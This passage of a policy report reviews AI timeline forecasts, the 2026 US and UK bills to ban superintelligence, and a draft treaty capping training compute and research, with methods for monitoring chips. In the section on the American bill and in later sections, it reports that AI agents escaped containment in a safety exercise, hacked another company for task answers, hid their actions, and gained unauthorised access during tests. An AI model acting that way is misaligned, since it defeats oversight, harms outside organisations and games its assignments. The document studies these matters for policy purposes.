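The 2026 panel's forecasts also nearly proved too low, before the survey had even closed. The Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the deadline, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median implied a doubling time of about seven months, but recent models had been improving faster than that.

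The experts also seem to expect a sharp slowdown. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. A slowdown is possible for the reasons Ord gives, but respondents may also have answered the two questions without comparing them.

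Forecasts have sometimes moved later. Some of the people who answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey also answered the 2019 survey, and their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, although *Forecasting AI Progress* found that the change was not statistically significant in such a small group. GPT-2 was released in those years and game-playing AI advanced greatly, so researchers' long-range dates apparently don't follow progress very closely from year to year.

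There are good reasons not to defer to either AI researchers or superforecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cautions that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Superforecasters are, but they earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

### How far surveys and compute models agree

The recent surveys give dates close to those of the older compute models: 2042 from AI Impacts and conditional dates of 2047 and 2050 from the panel, compared with Davidson's 2043 and Cotra's original 2052. Epoch AI's model based on scaling laws gives an earlier median of 2036 with its default inputs, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Forecasts that use the measured growth in compute and ability, such as Crox's rerun of Davidson's model and the AI Futures forecasts, differ more from the surveys, and most of them give dates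 around 2030 or earlier.

Some of that gap comes from definitions. An AI that could automate most research at an AI company but couldn't repair a roof would count as what the AI Futures Project is forecasting, but not as high-level machine intelligence. Differences in expected growth also contribute to the gap, as the experiment with Cotra's model showed.

The most important disagreement is probably about whether compute is enough. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that current methods would be enough. Compute models mostly assume that existing methods will work at some scale. A researcher who doubts this can accept every measurement of compute and still expect AGI decades later than the models predict. However, about two-thirds of the same respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within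 five years, so at least 18% must have thought this while also believing that AGI takes a breakthrough.

Forecasters' record on shorter-term questions is a reason to expect advanced AI somewhat earlier than the survey medians. It doesn't justify adopting the earliest dates, because most of their known errors concern benchmarks, prices and spending rather than AI's ability to do whole jobs.

### Researchers' views on risk and pace

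AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when the mean was 18.3%. These answers are guesses about something without precedent, and there is no track record to check them against. Respondents split almost evenly on what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster than the current pace, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

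## What the proposed bans say

Two bills from September 2026 would ban superintelligence, one in the United States and the other in the United Kingdom. Neither is close to becoming law. Unlike forecasters, the bills' drafters had to try to define superintelligence clearly enough for a court to decide whether somebody has built it.

### The American bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their announcement referred to a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing.

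The bill combines a permanent prohibition on superintelligence with a moratorium and a licensing rule. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prohibition covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing such a system.

The moratorium applies to advanced AI that falls short of superintelligence. It would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Licensing would then replace it, and companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Because the moratorium has no fixed end date, a president who disliked the law could not weaken it by leaving the regulator unstaffed, which would only prolong the pause.

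The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. It would monitor leading systems from development onwards and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command. It could order a company to disable a system or disconnect it from the internet. If a superintelligence were built despite the ban, the department would supervise its destruction. This would work only if officials found every copy, which could be hard because the weights of a leading model can fit on a portable drive.

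People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

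Tom's Guide reports that the prison sentences apply to company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who break the law recklessly. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove only that a developer knew a training run might well produce a superintelligence and went ahead without a good reason, even if the developer didn't mean to build one.

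The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, working with allies and using tools such as export controls. The new department would share this work with the State Department. The domestic ban would apply even before an agreement was reached, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without one.

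### Two versions of the definition

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have published two definitions of the AI they want to ban. Their one-page summary from the time of the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

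The first wording would ban human-level AI as well as superintelligence, while the second would allow AI that only equals people. The first could also cover a brain emulation running at normal human speed, if a court accepted that an emulation is an AI system.

The second wording is probably closer to the bill as introduced. The Associated Press received the bill before its release, and its report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also describes a system that exceeds human ability. The sponsors therefore seem to have raised the threshold for banning a system in the three weeks after their announcement.

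The first wording resembles the Cybernews poll's definition of AGI. Roughly one in five respondents thought AGI already existed, and they might conclude that companies were already breaking a law that used this wording. Far fewer respondents thought superintelligence already existed.

Neither version specifies which humans the AI has to outperform, or by how much. A system slightly better than the average person in 60% of fields would arguably exceed human performance "across most domains", but it would fall far short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

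Both versions also include AI that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This part of the definition could apply to an AI that was worse than people at most things but very good at hacking and manipulation.

The September summary also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Developers can improve a finished model by connecting it to other software, training it a little more or giving it more time to reason. Without this clause, a company could stop just short of the limit and let its customers make the remaining improvements.

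### Banning the warning signs

An AI system's abilities are hard to measure before training ends, and by then a forbidden system would already exist. The bill therefore also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists as examples the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions.

Casar emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If AI could go from human level to superintelligence within a year, the last practical chance to intervene by law may be to stop AI from taking over AI research.

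But this ban also needs a dividing line. The press release describes the banned capability as AI developing new AI "instead of humans". By Anthropic's measure, Claude already leads some of the company's AI research under human supervision. A company could argue that its system is legal as long as an employee approves each step, even if the employee understands little of the work. The new department would have to decide how much supervision is enough.

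### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Staff at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, drafted the bill. Its purpose is to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

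In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one member had already asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain and champion an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026).

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support Sobel's bill but is "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Without government support, a private member's bill has little chance of passing. MPs debate these bills on only a few Fridays each session, and once time runs out on the day, a single objection can stop a bill from going further. The Commons listed Sobel's bill for a second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November.

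Even if the bill passed, its direct effect would be limited. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and would have to comply, but most other leading developers do their main work in the United States or China. Figueiredo says the bill is intended as a first step towards international rules, a more realistic aim for a British law than stopping superintelligence by itself.

ControlAI has favoured banning warning signs of superintelligence since at least 2024. Its policy plan from that year, *A Narrow Path*, proposed prohibiting AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of the environment in which developers run them. Regulators could look for either ability before superintelligence exists. A strict ban on systems that can break out would probably affect several companies immediately. MeriTalk reports that in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta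 reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although in some cases a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open.

### Testing the definitions on real systems

The table shows how five possible legal tests would apply to a leading language model of 2026, such as Claude Mythos Preview, and to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program. The last row covers a hypothetical ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that existing laws use for other purposes.

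| A ban on AI that… | Leading language model | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| matches people across a broad range of tasks | arguably illegal | legal |
| exceeds people across most domains | probably legal | legal |
| could disempower humanity | probably legal, but hard to test | legal |
| can deceive people or modify its own functions | probably illegal | unclear |
| took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train | almost certainly illegal | legal |

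AlphaGo Zero is easy to classify under tests based on ability because it can only play Go. Mythos Preview, a language model, is much harder to classify. It did better than people on some research decisions, but models still struggle with messy work, and almost all the measurements come from software and research. The regulator's verdict would depend on which domains it counted and how it weighted them.

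A law could adopt a stricter standard, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. That standard would be clearer but very expensive to test, and a system could be dangerous long before meeting it.

A definition based on outcomes comes closest to what supporters of a ban fear, and it excludes harmless systems, however capable they are. But it is hard to apply, because no regulator can safely test whether an AI could overthrow a government. Officials could test for parts of that ability, such as hacking or avoiding shutdown, but they could still disagree about whether those parts together would be enough. The danger also depends on how a model is used. The same model is more dangerous if an army has connected it to weapons than if it runs on an isolated computer.

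The ban on warning signs would have surprising results if a court read it literally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to conceal their behaviour, so leading language models can deceive. AlphaGo Zero's weights changed as it played against itself, which someone might describe as modifying its own functions. A poker program deceives people when it bluffs, but no sensible regulator would ban it, so the department's rules would have to limit the terms to dangerous forms of these abilities. But the rule about weapons could usefully cover a narrow program for designing viruses, which no definition of superintelligence would include.

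Compute is by far the easiest quantity to check, and a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it. Grok 4 used about five times the limit in the table, so it would have been illegal. AlphaGo Zero used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But the amount of compute doesn't show what a model can do, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, a developer could train a model as capable as Grok 4 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP by around the end of 2026, about a year and a half after Grok 4's release in July 2025. At 10× a year, the date would be spring 2026. The limit would therefore have to fall over time, which the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute allows.

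A workable ban would probably combine these tests, using a compute threshold to choose which systems officials examine and tests of ability to decide what happens to those systems. The American bill may come fairly close to this. Tom's Guide reports that the bill restricts advanced AI systems that meet "certain technical requirements", while its ban on superintelligence depends on ability.

### Is the definition too vague to enforce?

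TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have outperformed people at particular tasks for decades. Regulators would have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable, with no natural boundary to guide them.

In the United States, an unclear definition is also a constitutional problem. Ordinary people must be able to tell what a criminal law forbids, and courts can strike down a law that doesn't meet this standard. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had been unable to apply it consistently. A defendant facing 20 years in prison could argue that "exceeds human cognitive performance" is at least as unclear.

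The bill's design partly answers the objection that it is too vague. Companies would submit their plans to the department in advance, so they could find out whether a project was legal before spending money on it. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), noting that a business may be able to clarify a rule by asking the authorities. It also noted that a law is less likely to be unfairly vague if it punishes only people who had a guilty state of mind, and recklessness counts as one. The list of warning signs also helps, because testers can check whether a system helps with weapons more easily than they can check for superintelligence in general.

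This answer works better for large companies than for individuals, and better for today's models than for the first system that might be superintelligent. The department would have to approve or reject a training run based on a prediction of the model's abilities, and scaling laws are a poor guide to which new abilities a larger model will have. A cautious department could reject any run meant to go well beyond existing models. The ban would then work as a cap on training, however the law defined superintelligence.

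In September President Trump announced that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", on the grounds that "artificial" makes it sound fake. If the new usage spreads, future laws may have to specify that a ban on superintelligence does not cover all AI.

### Existing laws that use compute thresholds

Legislators in Europe, California and New York have avoided much of this difficulty by using compute to trigger duties instead of a ban.

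| Law | Training compute above | What it requires of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; large companies must publish a safety plan |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | duties similar to California's, with 72 hours to report incidents |

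The EU only presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model that does pose such a risk. The EU's outright prohibitions cover uses of AI, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, rather than levels of capability. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a small laboratory that trained an equally dangerous model would have lighter duties.

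Grok 4 exceeds all of these thresholds, by a factor of 50 in Europe and 5 in the two states, but xAI can still train and sell it. This is the main reason a rough measure like compute is acceptable in these laws. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. In a ban, the same mistake would outlaw a useful product, and a threshold set too high could allow the system the ban was meant to prevent.

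Other American bills follow the same approach. Capitol News Illinois reported in 2026 that the Illinois Senate had voted 52–5 for a bill that is modelled on the laws of California and New York and would also require outside audits. In Congress, a bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would create a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine violators at least $1 million a day. According to Congress Docket, which tracks legislation, the programme would help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence and propose ways to oversee it. The government would therefore collect evidence before legislators decided on a ban, which is reasonable unless superintelligence is close enough to make the delay risky.

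### Support and opposition

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. The proposed ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". The statement's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. Sanders quoted the statement in an earlier bill to halt the construction of data centres (*AI Data Center Moratorium*, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

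The statement allows for an eventual end to the prohibition, while the press release for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act promises a permanent ban. The statement also describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, a much higher threshold than either of the sponsors' definitions sets. Someone who signed the statement has therefore not necessarily endorsed the Act.

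Polls show wide public concern about AI, but their wording matters too. *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports that Sanders cited figures in a column for The Atlantic showing that 91% of Americans think AI needs safeguards, 74% distrust the heads of AI companies and 73% worry that AI could threaten human survival. A person could agree with all three statements and still prefer regulation to a ban. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults more directly about superhuman AI, and 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This is better evidence of support for a prohibition, but the 64% combines two different positions, and the Institute itself campaigns for a prohibition.

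Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the American bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Employees rarely say such things publicly about their employer's main goal, but a few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think.

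Their employers have not gone as far. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has described gradually raising the permitted level of intelligence as safety methods improve, which assumes that someone will eventually build superintelligence. Some campaigners are also cautious. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

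President Trump opposes banning superintelligence. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage it, not rein it in, and he described AI as a winner-take-all race with China. His administration prefers voluntary measures. An executive order in June created a process through which developers can choose to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord cannot be enforced in court, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

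Sanders had urged Trump to use Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month to seek limits on AI, including a ban on superintelligence. He compared this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Reuters reported that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which does not commit either of them to limits.

The American bill was still in committee in early November, and the Associated Press gave it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends. In a December speech, Sanders called AI a national emergency and promised to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

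## Whether limits on compute and research could be enforced

The American and British bills would leave a regulator or a court to decide which systems count as superintelligence. The most detailed design for an international ban mostly avoids that question by limiting computation. That design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a complete draft treaty with commentary on nearly every article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, and they describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise.

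The draft defines superintelligence as an AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for those abilities, so under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence.

### The limits in the draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, and either country could veto its decisions. The rules for a training run depend on how much compute it uses:

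| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, when training an existing model further | forbidden |

The proposed ban would limit training compute to a tenth of the level at which the EU imposes extra obligations on developers. Grok 4 used 500 times the ban's limit, and Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

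In the monitored band, a developer would have to report each run beforehand and give inspectors access to the code and data. The run could use only training methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the 10²⁴ limit.

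The draft also forbids anyone to keep AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. An unmonitored cluster of 16, running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, could reach the monitored band, at 10²² FLOP, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the forbidden band, at 10²⁴.

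Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, register it and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving problems in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the superintelligence. They might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues expect that meeting these conditions could take decades.

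These conditions are loose, and the draft doesn't specify who would judge whether the world had met them. Changing the agreement requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force even if the other wanted to end it. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

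### Why governments could track AI chips

The supply of AI chips has other bottlenecks besides TSMC's dominance. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three factories support the manufacturing process used for most of these chips, and that two or three companies dominate the market for their high-speed memory. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. AI chips also have large memory and specialised circuits that inspectors could use to distinguish them from phone chips. China's growing domestic chip industry complicates this, but China would be a party to the agreement.

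AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario, recommends a similar deal between the United States and China, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project's forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in very large data centres and manufacturers' customer records lead to the rest.

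Large sites are also conspicuous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images, alongside other methods, to independently check what companies disclose. The table compares sites of different sizes. Its power-use estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) for the largest site and from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) for the next three. The training times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed.

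| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | Time to perform 10²⁷ FLOP | Difficulty of finding it, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 4 months | easy |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 years | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 32 years | unclear |
| 100 | 100 kW | 320 years | perhaps quite difficult |
| 16 | about 16 kW | 2,000 years | challenging |

With current methods, a site small enough to be hard to find would take decades or centuries to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. A site that could finish in a few months would use as much electricity as about 100,000 American homes.

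Investigators couldn't identify an AI site from its electricity use alone. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. A one-megawatt site draws about as much power as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. Investigators would have to combine electricity data with sales records, satellite images and human sources.

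None of these sources gives a measured probability that investigators would find a hidden large site. The closest figure is a median estimate, mentioned in comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, that a secret project would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. That is about the size of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, and at 40% of peak speed it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under three weeks. The estimate assumes that the world's supply of chips keeps growing, so it probably overstates what a country could hide today, but it means that finding 98.5% of chips may not be enough.

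### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would also need to know whether the chips at a declared site are running an existing model, which the draft allows, or training a new one. Scher and colleagues propose cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could also restrict those connections. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

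At least one of these methods has done well in tests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter, mounted outside the chips, that detects training hidden among declared work of another kind. Over a long training run, it caught most attempts at concealment within a day. The most effective concealment the researchers found was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it nearly doubled the compute needed. This is encouraging for declared sites, but inspectors can't use the meter at a site they don't know about.

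Monitoring devices built into the chips could eventually replace many inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing devices secure enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years. Until then, the agreement would depend on people having physical access to the chips.

The draft provides for short-notice inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council must approve each one unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body learns. It also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

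The coalition would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions against violators. The draft allows coalition members to sabotage or bomb the hardware as a last resort, even in a country that never joined. It limits these attacks to what is necessary to stop the development of superintelligence and requires them to end once the threat is gone.

### How quickly a cap wears away

As algorithms improve, training needs less compute, so a training run that a cap forbids will eventually fit under it. If training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, 1,000 times the cap, the number of years until it fits is log(1,000) divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the required compute falls each year. The table gives this number for several rates of progress, and the time until the same training would no longer need monitoring.

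| Algorithmic progress per year | Until the training fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Until it fits under 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 6× | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 10× | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 60× | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

Scher and colleagues use 3× in their argument. That may be too optimistic, because a cap also has to stop developers who copy the leaders, and the compute needed to copy them falls faster.

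Detection gets harder as the computing needed for a given task falls. If it falls threefold each year, work that would occupy 1,000 H100s for 32 years today would take them 16 days six years from now, and a site of that size may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues argue that if this continued, enforcement would eventually require monitoring home computers, which they consider wrong even if it were possible.

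The technical body could lower the limits as algorithms improved. In an emergency, its head could do so immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree. But each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under inspection, and algorithms don't improve at a steady pace. The Transformer, for example, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year.

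### How much a limit on compute would slow AI

The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old rate after the cap takes effect. They might not, because researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this connection with two equations:

**time horizon = F(A × C)**

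**yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is training compute, and E is the compute used for experiments. F is a function that turns effective compute into a time horizon, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new improvements rises faster, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more.

If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too, at λ ÷ β times the rate of E. The growth of compute therefore determines how fast both training compute and algorithms improve. Halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, as long as every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount.

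Whitfill and colleagues tested that last condition by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. Ten times as much compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. This relationship held fairly well across a 10,000-fold range, though it levelled off slightly for the largest models. Two families are limited evidence, and the team estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

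They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. On those projections, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implied. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays would be longer still, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

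These dates are based on the older trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. If they instead double every four months, as they have more recently, a one-month horizon would arrive in summer 2027, 20 months after Claude Opus 4.5. Under the model, if compute had grown half as fast from the start, that wait would double to 40 months, until spring 2029.

A treaty could stop the growth of research compute, which would slow the cap's erosion. Suppose algorithms are improving 3× a year when E stops growing. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gain would have taken 6.3 years. If β is 1, A instead increases by the same amount every year, and the gain takes about 900 years. If β is 0.5, it takes 56 years. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI, which is consistent with either value of β, depending on λ.

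This result depends on an assumption that favours compute limits. The model treats experimental compute as the only input to research, so it rules out AI researchers improving algorithms without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers, halving the growth of compute still reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But we can't infer from this what millions of AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips. In an earlier study of AI companies, Whitfill and Wu got contradictory results on whether researchers can make up for scarce compute.

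Many useful ideas have also needed very little computing. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, examined the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s. The draft would let anyone own twice that many H100s without monitoring. A limit on chips would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress without ending it.

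### Restricting research and checking compliance

The draft treaty therefore restricts research too. It covers new training methods for general-purpose AI that would produce much more capable models or use much less compute. It also covers better AI chips, new ways to make them, and training methods that would work outside monitored sites. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

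Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor forbidden research because few people have the skills to do it. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and millions know the basics. Under their proposal, governments would interview the people most likely to do forbidden research, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

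Scher has since examined 28 ways to check or encourage compliance with a treaty, without trying to settle which research it should forbid. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. He suggests rewarding people who report secret AI projects, as the United States does for securities fraud. It pays those whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and these rewards have totaled more than $2 billion since 2010.

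Scher favours monitoring known AI organisations with software that reads their code and flags forbidden work, so that human inspectors see only what they need to. He also recommends checking every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret project might discover a new method using a few chips, but it could not use that method at a monitored data centre without revealing it to inspectors. Some of these tools still need a lot of development.

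Criminal penalties would also reduce the amount of research that inspectors had to find. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. If progress fell in proportion, an improvement of 3× a year would become 1.1% to 12% a year, and a 1,000-fold gain would take between 60 and 600 years. This calculation is too simple, because the people who carried on might be the most capable or have government backing, but it shows why a research ban could be useful even if some people broke it.

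Scher thinks the hardest problem is a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Today a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, who can reveal it. If AI becomes able to do the research, the project will need only chips and a copy of the model. Governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than they could monitor people without violating anyone's rights, but only on chips they had found. Scher is unsure whether countries could verify compliance with these restrictions.

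### Objections to the design

Scher and colleagues argue for tracking down chips that companies have already sold, even though newer ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power. They say the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips, however small a share of the world's supply they are. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of holding some chips back.

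The chips in declared sites are a risk too. If a government abandoned the treaty, it could start a forbidden training run on them almost at once. Destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries time to respond, because rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. They rely on monitoring and the threat of force to deter governments from abandoning the treaty.

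The AI Futures Project accepts more of this risk. Plan A strictly limits algorithmic progress but lets the supply of legal computing grow. The reason, according to comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, is that better algorithms spread to secret projects but computing power does not, so growth in legal computing leaves a secret project further behind. Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly switch them to AI research if the rules collapsed. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, concedes that a version of the plan based mainly on limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

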